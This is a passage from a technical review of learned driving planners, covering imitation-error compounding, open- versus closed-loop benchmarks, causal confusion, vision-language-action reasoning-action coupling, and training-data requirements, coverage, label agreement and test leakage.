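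A standard bound describes the worst case. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), it goes back to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose a trip consists of H decisions, and in familiar scenes the planner gets each one wrong with probability ε. If it never recovers from its first mistake, that mistake spoils all the remaining decisions too. The expected number of spoiled decisions is then at most

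ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

At ten decisions a second, a one-minute trip has 600 decisions. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 18 spoiled decisions per trip on average, and doubling the length of the trip quadruples it. But if the planner always recovers within k decisions, the bound for a trip of H decisions is about εHk, which grows in proportion to the length of the trip. With immediate recovery, the bound for the one-minute trip is about 0.06 spoiled decisions.

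Error in imitation learning therefore does not always grow with the square of the trip length. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) constructs an example in which this growth is unavoidable, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, even asking the expert for advice during training does not help. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, error can grow exponentially with the length of the trip, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the choice of loss, and notes that experiments in favour of asking the expert usually do not separate the effect of asking from the effect of the loss. For a real car, it is important to know where it can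 recover from an error.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) is the classic experiment on recovery. Its planner learned from about 60 days of real driving and received detected objects from a separate system. Some versions also trained on artificial examples in which the car was shifted by up to half a metre, turned by up to 60 degrees, and given a smooth path back. In each of 20 simulated test scenarios, the car started off its line before a curve. The planner trained without the artificial examples recovered in none of them. Planners trained with the examples recovered in half, and those that also had extra penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and less emphasis on imitation, recovered in all 20.

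Recent models still often have this problem inside junctions. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published end-to-end models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. In one simulator, each turn had eight slightly different starts. The models mostly corrected the initial errors in heading and speed on the straight road before the junction, but often failed to recover inside it. Most models passed between a quarter and two fifths of the turns from some starts but failed the same turns from others.

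Gao and colleagues then ran intervention experiments with two of the published models and one they had trained. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made the models fail 22 of 88 turns that they otherwise passed, counting only the harmful direction of rotation for each model. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused a failure in only 1 of 176 runs. In a separate test on 71 failed turns, they rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by no more than one or two degrees. This rescued 36 turns, compared with 3 when the direction of rotation was random. The correction requires the human driver's path, so it can only be used for diagnosis.

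The study also casts doubt on the lesson people often take from *ChauffeurNet*. Gao and colleagues trained their model further on examples of returning to the lane after a push. It then completed 23 of 27 turns with a similar push, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without those examples. On ordinary turns, it did no better in any of the simulators and clearly worse in one. *ChauffeurNet*'s recovery test also started with the car off its line, so it could not have shown whether such training helps on ordinary turns. Training on errors the model made by itself was more useful, and leaving those examples out reduced the share of turns completed by 9 to 15 percentage points.

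### Why open-loop scores miss these failures

An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording, and the plan has no effect on the next scene. In a closed-loop test, the car follows its plan and the simulator updates the scene in response, so only this kind of test can reveal errors that accumulate. Open-loop results can also mislead. In *ChauffeurNet*, the plain imitator came closer to the human path than the full planner on 10,000 recorded examples, even though the full planner drove far better.

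Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found the same conflict on a larger scale. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving that gives planners the true scene, and ran 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score measures closeness to the human path over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores measure collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. All of them run from 0 to 100:

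| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The planner PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it received only the route's centreline and the car's own motion and had no information about other vehicles. In closed loop, IDM, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, outperformed every learned planner.

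Two features of nuPlan favour the rule-based planners. First, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out, the reacting traffic also follows IDM. This can't be the main reason they do well, since IDM did just as well against recorded traffic. Second, PDM-Closed chooses among 15 candidate paths with a scoring rule that closely resembles nuPlan's own, so its score of 92 overstates its lead.

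Many learned planners still struggle to match PDM-Closed in closed loop, according to *RAD-LAD* (2026), although its own planner clearly outperforms PDM-Closed through dynamic replanning and goal-directed optimisation. Learned planners also trail a rule-based planner in dangerous events. Gao and colleagues cite results from NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark covering 28 kinds of these events, where the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases and the rule-based planner in 81%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports a success rate of only 29% for one learned planner.

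Open-loop tests have improved as well. NAVSIM, now the most common one, checks whether a four-second plan causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to make progress, instead of only measuring its distance from the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop results with Bench2Drive's closed-loop driving score. NAVSIM's score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score across eight models, while average distance from the recorded path had no significant correlation with it across seven.

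This is encouraging for ranking models, but eight is a small number, and a good rank does not mean a model drives well. In Gao and colleagues' study, four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the simulator. NAVSIM starts every plan at or near a position a human driver reached, so the models never had to recover from their own errors.

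The difference matters when a company decides whether to release an update. *ContinualDrive* (2026) retrained a planner in 12 ways and applied two rules under which a new version passes if its open-loop error falls. Six versions passed each rule, and seven passed at least one. Each of the seven scored lower in closed loop than the planner it would have replaced, although the drop was statistically clear for only three.

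A closed-loop failure can also come from the controller that turns the plan into steering and braking. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that plans with good open-loop scores can contain points that a controller cannot follow well. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulators, changing the controller halved the number of turns their model passed. Engineers should therefore repeat a failed run with another controller before they retrain the planner. They should also test in more than one simulator, because models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used and 36% in the others.

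### Misleading cues

Causal confusion occurs when a planner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. The most common example is the car's own past motion. If a car waits at a red light for 40 seconds and the recording has ten frames a second, the driver's action changes in only one of the 400 frames. A planner that always repeats the previous action would match the driver in the other 399 but would stay stopped when the light turned green.

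*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) displayed the previous action as a number on the screen of Atari games to give the learner a cue it was likely to rely on. It also discussed driving planners, which predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse when they had access to the car's past path.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, looked for the effect in a more realistic setting. They collected 100 hours of expert driving in CARLA, trained most models on 10 of them, and tested in two towns and six kinds of weather. Each model had to complete 25 trips at each of three traffic levels, and any serious collision ended the trip. The models stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, because low speed and no acceleration occur together in the data. More recordings could even make driving worse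 when they added mostly routine scenes. As a countermeasure, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which made it less dependent on the speed reading.

Dauner and colleagues measured the effect by first giving a simple planner only the car's current state, then adding the previous two seconds of motion. With the added motion history, the planner's open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38.

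To confirm a suspected cue, engineers change it and keep everything else the same. *ChauffeurNet* hid the past path in half of the training examples, then tested the planner in 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign, and it responded correctly in all of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in scenes where oncoming traffic should have kept it waiting behind an obstacle. Once the car pointed 10 to 15 degrees towards the other lane, the planner abruptly output normal driving speed. The expert had pulled out only when the road was free, so the planner had learned to use the car's heading as a cue to go.

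Removing an input that worsens driving can create a new fault. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's speed out of the planner's input because including it had made driving worse. The planner then appeared to infer the car's speed from the speed limit. In a scene with a crossing pedestrian, it planned to stop closer to the person as the limit rose and nothing else changed.

Closed-loop tests do not reveal every shortcut. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared DrivoR, a camera-based model, with a version that had no camera. On one photorealistic benchmark with little traffic interaction, the version without a camera scored 32.2% and the original DrivoR scored 36.4%. To reveal such shortcuts, a test has to include road users that the car cannot anticipate from its own motion or the map.

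### Several valid manoeuvres and uncertain intentions

Suppose an object lies in the middle of a wide lane, and 60% of drivers pass it 2 metres to the left and 40% pass it 2 metres to the right. A planner that minimises the squared error learns the average path, 0.4 metres left of centre, and hits the object. Minimising the absolute error gives the median, here the left-hand path. A planner that predicts a probability for each possible position can choose the most likely one, as *ChauffeurNet* does. Engineers can recognise the fault by plotting the recorded paths for similar scenes. If the paths form two groups and the planned path runs between them, the planner is averaging, and more recordings of the same kind will not correct it.

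Open-loop scores can rank a planner that runs off the road above one that stays on it. In one of Dauner and colleagues' scenes, IDM took a different lane from the human driver and scored poorly, although it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane and scored well, but ran off the road in closed loop.

Other road users also have several options. A car in the next lane may stay there or cut in, and if the prediction contains only the likelier option, the planner may not leave room for the other. Conrad and Schildbach mention a common approach that treats each intention as a separate mode and the remaining uncertainty about the path as noise. A planner that guards against every mode may brake for every neighbouring vehicle. They expect such overcautious driving where right of way is unclear or people break the rules, and propose a planner that accounts for how others will react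 to it.

Replaying the scene with the other car's actual path in place of the predicted one shows whether prediction was at fault, but the other driver might have acted differently if the automated car had behaved differently. A planner can also score well without recognising intentions. PDM-Closed assumes that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, yet it did best on nuPlan. In CARLA, Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner slowed down for a parked car before it pulled out, apparently because it recognised the unusual row of parked cars. When they placed the automated car less than 6 metres from the same parked car, the planner set a target speed of 36 km/h and would have hit it.

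### Priorities in the wrong order

Some planners choose the path with the best total score. If such a planner counts 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 1,000 for a collision, it will accept a 1% risk of collision to gain 20 metres, because the gain is worth 20 points and the expected deduction is only 10. The planner would wait instead only if the deduction for a collision exceeded 2,000. If the log contains the scores of the rejected paths, engineers can identify this cause quickly by finding a safe path that the planner ranked lower.

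The weights are hard to set. For example, Conrad and Schildbach propose a strong penalty on hard braking in their motorway planner to protect the car from tailgaters, but if the penalty is too strong, the car may brake too late for an obstacle ahead.

Planners trained by imitation also have priorities, but they have no list of weights to inspect. *ChauffeurNet* added a penalty for overlapping with other vehicles, but the planner still hit a parked car in about half of 20 scenarios. Collisions fell to 10% only when training omitted the imitation term for a random half of the examples. The resulting planner was too aggressive in two scenarios with a slow car ahead, where it tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

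Benchmarks can also encourage the wrong priorities, especially if developers use them as rewards for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe a version of Bench2Drive's scoring that multiplies the score by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Two spells of slow driving therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Most recent papers use a version that reports speed separately. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed that their planner often kept accelerating after a crash, which sometimes improved its score because it could finish the route. The planner's training data contained no crashes, and therefore no examples of what to do after one.

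Explanations based on a planner's priorities need to be checked. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SafeDrive ranked third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute the drop to excessive caution and penalties for slow driving. However, two models that overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive had made less progress than it did on NAVSIM, and the comparison used the version of the score without those penalties. Some other weakness may be responsible.

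### End-to-end models

In an end-to-end model, training for a good path also adjusts the layers that process the images. The model can keep information that an object list would drop, such as a fence or a faint figure below a detector's threshold, and developers do not have to decide in advance which categories matter. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues' end-to-end model outperformed the modular systems they compared it with. On Bench2Drive, the share of routes completed without an infraction rose from 16% for UniAD (2023) to about 70% for the best models in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Larger networks and better data also contributed, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of joint training.

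However, the replay test no longer works as described, because there is no place to insert the true object list. Even if the model produces such a list as an extra output, correcting it may not change the plan, since the plan may depend on other internal signals.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, show what engineers can do instead. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images, writes a short explanation and generates a path. In CARLA, they created pairs of scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. They considered three possible causes and tested each:

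| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is missing from the model's internal representation | Train a simple classifier to detect it from the model's internal numbers | Almost perfect separation (0.998, where 1 is perfect) |
| The model cannot generate a safe path | Steer path generation towards a stop, using the obstacle's exact position | Paths into the obstacle fell to 14.5% |
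| The obstacle has too little influence on the path | Remove one input at a time in real recordings | Removing past motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras |

The remaining 14.5% all had the obstacle at 8 metres, too close to stop. Cercola and colleagues conclude that the model registers the obstacle and can brake, but its past speed largely determines the plan. This is causal confusion in a model far larger than the 2019 models. The failure persisted in closed loop, in 24 reconstructed scenes where a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model slowed down but still hit the car in 13 of them. When the model was steered towards a stop, it hit none.

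The second test resembles a replay with the true scene, except that in a replay the planner receives the obstacle's position and has to decide what to do. Here, the added rule already requires a stop, so the test shows that the model can produce a safe path, but not whether it would choose one if it perceived the scene perfectly. The first test is also limited because, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier may find information that the model itself never uses. The two tests provide stronger evidence together than separately, though all the hazards were simulated. In the real recordings, the planned distance also followed the car's speed rather than the distance to the nearest object, but this is weaker evidence because most of those objects were parked at the kerb and required no braking.

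Engineers can also vary the images. If a model fails to brake for a pedestrian at night, they can render the same scene in daylight. If the model then plans safely, the cause was probably in perception; otherwise, better visibility probably would not have helped.

### Does the stated reasoning match the action?

A VLA model's explanation can safely substitute for the missing intermediate output only if the text influences the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some designs the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. If such a model outputs text saying it will stop for a pedestrian and then drives on, an engineer cannot safely conclude that perception worked and planning failed.

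In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models' explanations affect the paths they plan. They changed the meaning of each model's own explanation, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much further the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. They then compared this shift with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, the shift was 14–19% as large. In AutoVLA and ORION, it averaged only about 3%, while deleting the explanation or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16%. The paths of these two models seem to depend on the presence of some text, but very little on its content.

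They also compared the stated direction with the side on which the unedited path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155. The second result may exaggerate the mismatch because Alpamayo-1.5's text often describes small movements within the lane, and a car that moves slightly right on a road curving left still ends up to the left of where it started. AutoVLA's high match rate does not show that the text controls the path, since a model can describe its action correctly without using the description.

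Cercola and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between Alpamayo-1.5's explanations and its plans in braking. When they turned a stopped car 8 metres ahead from lengthwise to sideways across the lane, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

Training models to explain their decisions may still be worthwhile. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides, and a model can have the first without the second. After a failure, an engineer can therefore treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it by removing the object it names from the images and checking whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues ran this test on three of the models. The new explanations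 no longer mentioned the removed object, but in some scenes the path barely changed even though the stated manoeuvre switched from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left.

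## Specifying and checking the training data

Many of the errors described in the last two sections began with a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of pedestrians on unlit roads. Developers can find some of these gaps before training if they set requirements for the dataset and test it against them, as they do for other engineered parts of the vehicle.

### The dataset life cycle

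In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO divides this work into seven activities. For a stop-sign detector, they could look like this:

| Activity | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Ask how the data could be inadequate and what harm could follow | Without foggy images, the detector may miss signs in fog |
| Requirements | State what the data must contain, and link this to the safety requirements | A minimum number of signs at each level of fog |
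| Design | Choose sources, labels and the division into training and test data | Store the weather with every image |
| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the data | Record drives in autumn fog |
| Verification | Compare the data with the requirements | Count the signs at each level of fog |
| Validation | Check that the data suit their purpose | Train a detector and try it on foggy roads |
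| Maintenance | Update the data when roads, vehicle or requirements change | Add images of a new sign design |

The activities overlap. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) repeats the safety analysis during requirements, design and implementation. It applies HAZOP guide words to the data. For instance, analysts use "no" to check whether night-time pedestrians are missing. The word "validation" can be confusing, because machine-learning developers also use "validation set" to mean the data on which they compare model versions during development.

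A numerical requirement is easy to verify, but the number may have little to do with safety. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails, which exposes a fault in the labelling process. But a camera running at ten frames a second records 10,000 images in about 17 minutes, so the requirement does not ensure variety. Another example requirement accepts only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, which excludes a child whose head is just visible between two parked cars.

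### Five requirements for the stop-sign detector

Hawkins derives five data requirements for the British road-sign detector described earlier and checks them on about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes of sign:

| Criterion | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | The camera was a different one, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
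| Relevance | All signs are signs found on UK roads | Developers removed images of other signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers had training, and reviewers checked a random sample |
| Balance | Every sign in the British regulations has the same number of samples | Developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs |
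| Completeness | There are samples of every viable combination of six features, such as rain and glare | Developers found too little heavy rain and added artificial images |

The example is only an illustration, but real projects could easily repeat its weak points.

**Camera.** Two cameras with the same resolution can produce very different images. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a sign 75 centimetres tall and 80 metres away is 16 pixels tall through a 60-degree lens and 9 through a 90-degree lens. Hawkins notes that the images should also match the camera's mounting position, but the check does not include this. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a detector trained on images from vehicles may not work with an elevated camera, even for the same classes of object. Developers could test this cheaply by driving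 the target vehicle past a few hundred signs and comparing the miss rates.

**Foreign signs.** Removing the German signs from the set does not add the missing British ones. The set's size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 51,839 images of 43 types of sign according to *DARTS* (2018). GTSRB has no sign for a speed limit of 40, a common limit in Britain. The balance requirement covers every sign in the regulations, so it should reveal this gap, but only if developers start from the regulations rather than the existing classes.

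Merging all wildlife warning signs into one class is reasonable if the car should respond to all of them in the same way. But merging adds no training images, and the class's average score can hide the fact that the detector always misses a rare sign.

The accuracy requirement sets no upper limit on the size of a bounding box, so a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Even a box 10% too tall could make a sign 80 metres away appear about 7 metres too close, well beyond the permitted error of 1.2 metres.

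**Artificial weather.** Hawkins uses mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and randomly checks the AI-generated images. A reviewer can tell whether an image looks like rain, but not whether it disturbs the detector as much as real rain does. Developers can test this by keeping the few real images of heavy rain out of the training set and comparing the detector's miss rates on real and artificial rain. If it misses 5% of signs in artificial rain and 20% in real rain, the artificial images don't adequately represent real rain, even though they satisfy the data requirement.

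### Counting combinations

The completeness requirement is the hardest to meet. Rain, fog and glare angle have four possible values each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three. This makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations for each type of sign, or 74,304 for all 43 types. Even a perfectly even spread of 52,000 images would leave at least 22,000 of these cells empty.

Real images are also spread very unevenly. The GTSRB training images come in tracks of 30, each showing a single physical sign (*gtsrb dataset*). The 39,209 training images therefore show only about 1,300 signs, or 30 signs per type on average. Rain, fog and damage hardly change while a car approaches a sign, so most of the images in a track belong to the same few cells.

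Engineers can reduce the amount of data required by excluding impossible combinations. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software, leaves out left turns on straight roads, for example. If glare means sunlight, engineers might exclude it in darkness and in dense fog, which leaves 1,080 combinations per sign, or 46,440 in all. But this exclusion would be wrong if the detector must also handle glare from oncoming headlights, so each exclusion needs a justification.

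Covering only pairs or triples of values reduces the demand much further. One image of a slightly damaged sign in heavy rain, without fog, covers three pairs at once: heavy rain with slight damage, heavy rain with no fog, and slight damage with no fog. With all six features, each image covers 15 pairs and 20 triples. Without any exclusions, the numbers are:

| What the data must include | Cells per type of sign | Cells for 43 types | Minimum number of images |
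|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 183 | 7,869 | 688 |
| Every triple of values | 847 | 36,421 | 2,752 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 74,304 | 74,304 |

Covering every pair of values takes at least 16 images per type of sign, because rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 pairs. In practice the number is usually somewhat higher, and developers rarely find exactly the images they want.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as

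coverage = combinations of t values in the data / possible combinations of t values

where t is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. It also defines a measure for comparing two datasets, the share of combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data. If the test data contain 400 triples and 60 of them never occur in training, the share is 15%. Developers can make the same comparison with recordings from the road to find conditions that the vehicle meets but the training data lack.

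Covering every pair of conditions still guarantees little. It can miss failures that need three conditions at once, and it may leave only one image per cell, too few to learn from or to measure a miss rate. The detector may also behave differently within a cell. Hoss and colleagues point out that neural networks can react very strongly to slight changes in the weather, which makes it hard to argue from samples that the whole ODD is covered.

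The list of features may also be incomplete. Hawkins's simplified list leaves out snow, motion blur and distance, so a dataset could reach 100% coverage without any distant signs. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) therefore recommends checking whether every recording fits a category, as well as whether the data cover the ODD. Recordings that fit no category show where to extend the list.

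The order of the checks also matters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a study from aviation, first checks whether the data represent operating conditions and then whether all combinations occur, because new data change the distribution. But only deleting images can remove a combination from the dataset. In the stop-sign example, leaving out surplus speed-limit signs could remove the only one in fog and glare. Developers should therefore repeat both checks on the final dataset.

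### Label rules and agreement

Labellers need rules for cases that seem obvious but that people may judge differently, such as whether a box includes the hidden part of a sign, how small a sign must be before they can ignore it, and how much rust counts as damage. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. They identified 18 recurring types of error, including ambiguous instructions, inconsistent boxes around partly hidden objects, and labellers who did not know the purpose of their labels. One expert described uncertainty about whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant.

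The experts also described projects in which labellers had no way to report unclear rules, so the same errors kept recurring. The study does not show how common each error is in actual datasets, because it selected errors by how often the experts mentioned them. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, 2025) reports that rules also change during a project. Developers then have to relabel older images or record which version of the rules applied to them.

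To measure consistency, developers have several people label the same images. The plain rate of agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two people judge whether 1,000 signs are damaged. Both call 940 undamaged and 10 damaged, and they disagree about 50. They agree on 95% of the signs, but on only 10 of the 60 that at least one of them called damaged. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

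α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, here 0.05. Dₑ is the rate expected if all the answers were paired at random, here about 0.068. Alpha is therefore only 0.26.

*KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) adapts alpha to bounding boxes. The method first matches the boxes that different labellers drew around the same object, then compares their classes. A missing box counts as the answer "no object", so overlooked objects lower the score. By convention, a score of 0.8 or more means near-perfect agreement, 0.6 substantial and 0.4 moderate. A negative score points to a systematic error in the instructions or the process.

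High agreement between labellers does not prove that their labels are correct, since people who follow the same bad rule will agree. Suggestions can also influence labellers. In Cityscapes, Penquitt and colleagues found that labellers who saw a proposed class favoured it by about 6 percentage points more than labellers who saw no proposal, but they found no such bias in KITTI. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that participants correcting software-drawn boxes on images of Indian traffic left about 83% unchanged. The boxes may have been good, or accepting them may have been easier than correcting them. Developers can find out which by planting known errors among the suggestions and counting how many the labellers correct.

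Careful relabelling also leaves errors. Penquitt and colleagues had labellers search each image for missing objects in three rounds, but experts who later reviewed samples found the new labels still omitted 3.8% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI. Random checks like Hawkins's need to be large enough to detect such rates. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen boxes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Partly hidden signs need a separate sample, because the 300 would include few of them.

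### Separating training and test data

A test is too easy if its images are almost the same as those in training. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If developers chose them at random from GTSRB's training images, each test image would have about 23 others of the same physical sign in the training set, and the detector could score well by memorizing individual signs. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), GTSRB's own split avoids this by keeping each track (the images of one physical sign) together.

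The leakage rate is the share of test images that have a near-copy in the training set. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found rates of 46.9% and 67.6% for two common splits of a number-plate dataset. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of data-centre hardware, calculates a 64-bit code for each image and groups images whose codes differ from that of a central image in at most 6 bits. It then puts each whole group in either the training set or the test set. The leakage rate is 75% for a random split and 0% for the grouped one, but this measure detects only near-copies with similar codes. Two photographs of one stop sign from different angles may have very different codes, so road-sign data also need grouping by location.

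*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) shows how much test results can depend on whether the training data covers the same places. It examined models that draw a map of lanes and crossings from the car's sensor data. The public datasets kept each drive in one set, but different drives used the same streets. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2, 41.9% were. When the researchers separated the data by place, some methods lost more than 45 points of mAP, and some conclusions about which designs work best changed. Newer work has adopted this separation, including *MapLightning* (2026), which uses it by default and rejects another revised split because 2.1% of the samples still overlap.

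The effect is probably smaller for pedestrians, who don't stay in one place, but signs are as fixed as lanes. How far apart the training and test data should be depends on the ODD. A shuttle that always drives the same route can be tested on that route, using recordings from other days and seasons. A car meant to drive anywhere in the country needs test data from towns that are not in its training data.

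Developers also need a third set of data. In Hawkins's method, they train many candidate models and use the internal test data to select one. The selected model may have scored well partly by luck, just as the best of 50 students guessing on an exam will score above average. Final verification therefore uses the third set, which is collected by people who did not help develop the model.

### Balanced and natural proportions

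Balanced training data give rare signs more influence on the model. Balancing can also make the detector overestimate the probability of rare signs, so developers should set its confidence thresholds on data in which signs appear in their natural proportions.

Test data serve two purposes that require different proportions. To measure the miss rate in heavy rain, developers need many rainy images. To estimate the miss rate on the road, they have to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

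m = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

where p is the share of signs that the vehicle meets in a condition and m the miss rate there. Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs in ordinary weather and 20% in heavy rain, and 1% of signs occur in heavy rain. The overall miss rate is 2.2%. A test set with equal numbers from both conditions would give 11%, which overstates the miss rate on the road.

A test set with natural proportions would give the right average but little information about rain. Of 5,000 signs, about 50 would be in heavy rain. If the detector misses 10 of them, its true miss rate in heavy rain could be between about 11% and 33%. With 1,000 rainy signs and 200 misses, the range narrows to 18–23%. Testing each condition with enough images and applying the weights afterwards is therefore better. Hawkins likewise adds extreme conditions and difficult combinations to the verification data, such as fog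 with partly hidden signs in low light.

The share of a detector's reports that are false also depends on how many images contain the object. Suppose a detector finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames that contain one and reports a false one in 1% of the others. If half the test images show a stop sign, 99% of its reports are right, but on a road where one frame in 500 shows a stop sign, only 16% are right. Hawkins's requirement of a mean average precision of 0.90 depends on precision, so it means little unless it also specifies how many test images contain no stop sign.

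### Coverage and driving performance

Better coverage should make driving safer, but the evidence is indirect. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that models perform better when their training data cover more combinations. However, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised using such measures for neural networks.

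Adding more data does not reliably make up for poor coverage. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), open-loop results kept improving as the training data grew, but the average distance between failures in closed loop stopped improving at 256 hours of training data, at about 1 kilometre. Larger networks did not help. One likely reason is that recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovery.

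*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found the opposite trend, with collisions and departures from the road falling steadily as the number of training scenes grew. The two results may be compatible. The second study trained its reinforcement-learning models on at most 10,000 scenes of about nine seconds each, or 25 hours in total, which is far below the point where the first study's curve flattened. Those models also practised in a simulator, so they could learn from their own mistakes.

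The mix of training scenes also affects planner performance. *RAD-2* (2026) compared planners trained on scenes chosen for safety, scenes chosen for efficient driving, and both. Training only on the efficiency scenes made planners substantially less safe, while the mixture gave the best balance of safety and progress. In *Test-Time Coverage* (2026), a method that selects varied training examples did better than random selection of the same amount of data, scoring 94.7 for avoiding collisions compared with 92.7. However, another selection method had a slightly lower overall driving score than random selection.

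These studies measured results in simulators or benchmarks, and none establishes a level of coverage that makes a model safe. A dataset can also have a serious gap that its overall coverage figure does not show. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared real and simulated traffic and calculated an overall coverage of 62%, yet the simulated data almost entirely lacked scenes in which a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane at a junction. Developers should therefore check which cases are missing before they look at the percentage, and prioritise those that the vehicle will often meet or where a miss would be most dangerous.

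## Selecting new data and retraining

After a failure on the road, developers usually have only one recording of the condition that caused it, but retraining takes many more examples. The company's archive may already contain some, but it can hold millions of clips, too many to review by hand. Developers therefore need a way to find the relevant clips and add them to the training data without making the model worse in other conditions.

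### From a failure to a new model

The work runs in a loop, with a choice to make at every step:

| Step | Main choices | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Driver interventions, or comparison with slower offline software | Interventions point to errors with consequences; offline software also catches errors that nobody noticed |
| Retrieve similar scenes | Model uncertainty, disagreement between models, rarity, text or image search | Uncertainty is cheap to compute; search suits a condition that engineers can describe; rarity can reveal one that they cannot |
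| Label | People, offline software, or both | People cope better with unusual objects; software is cheap for ordinary ones |
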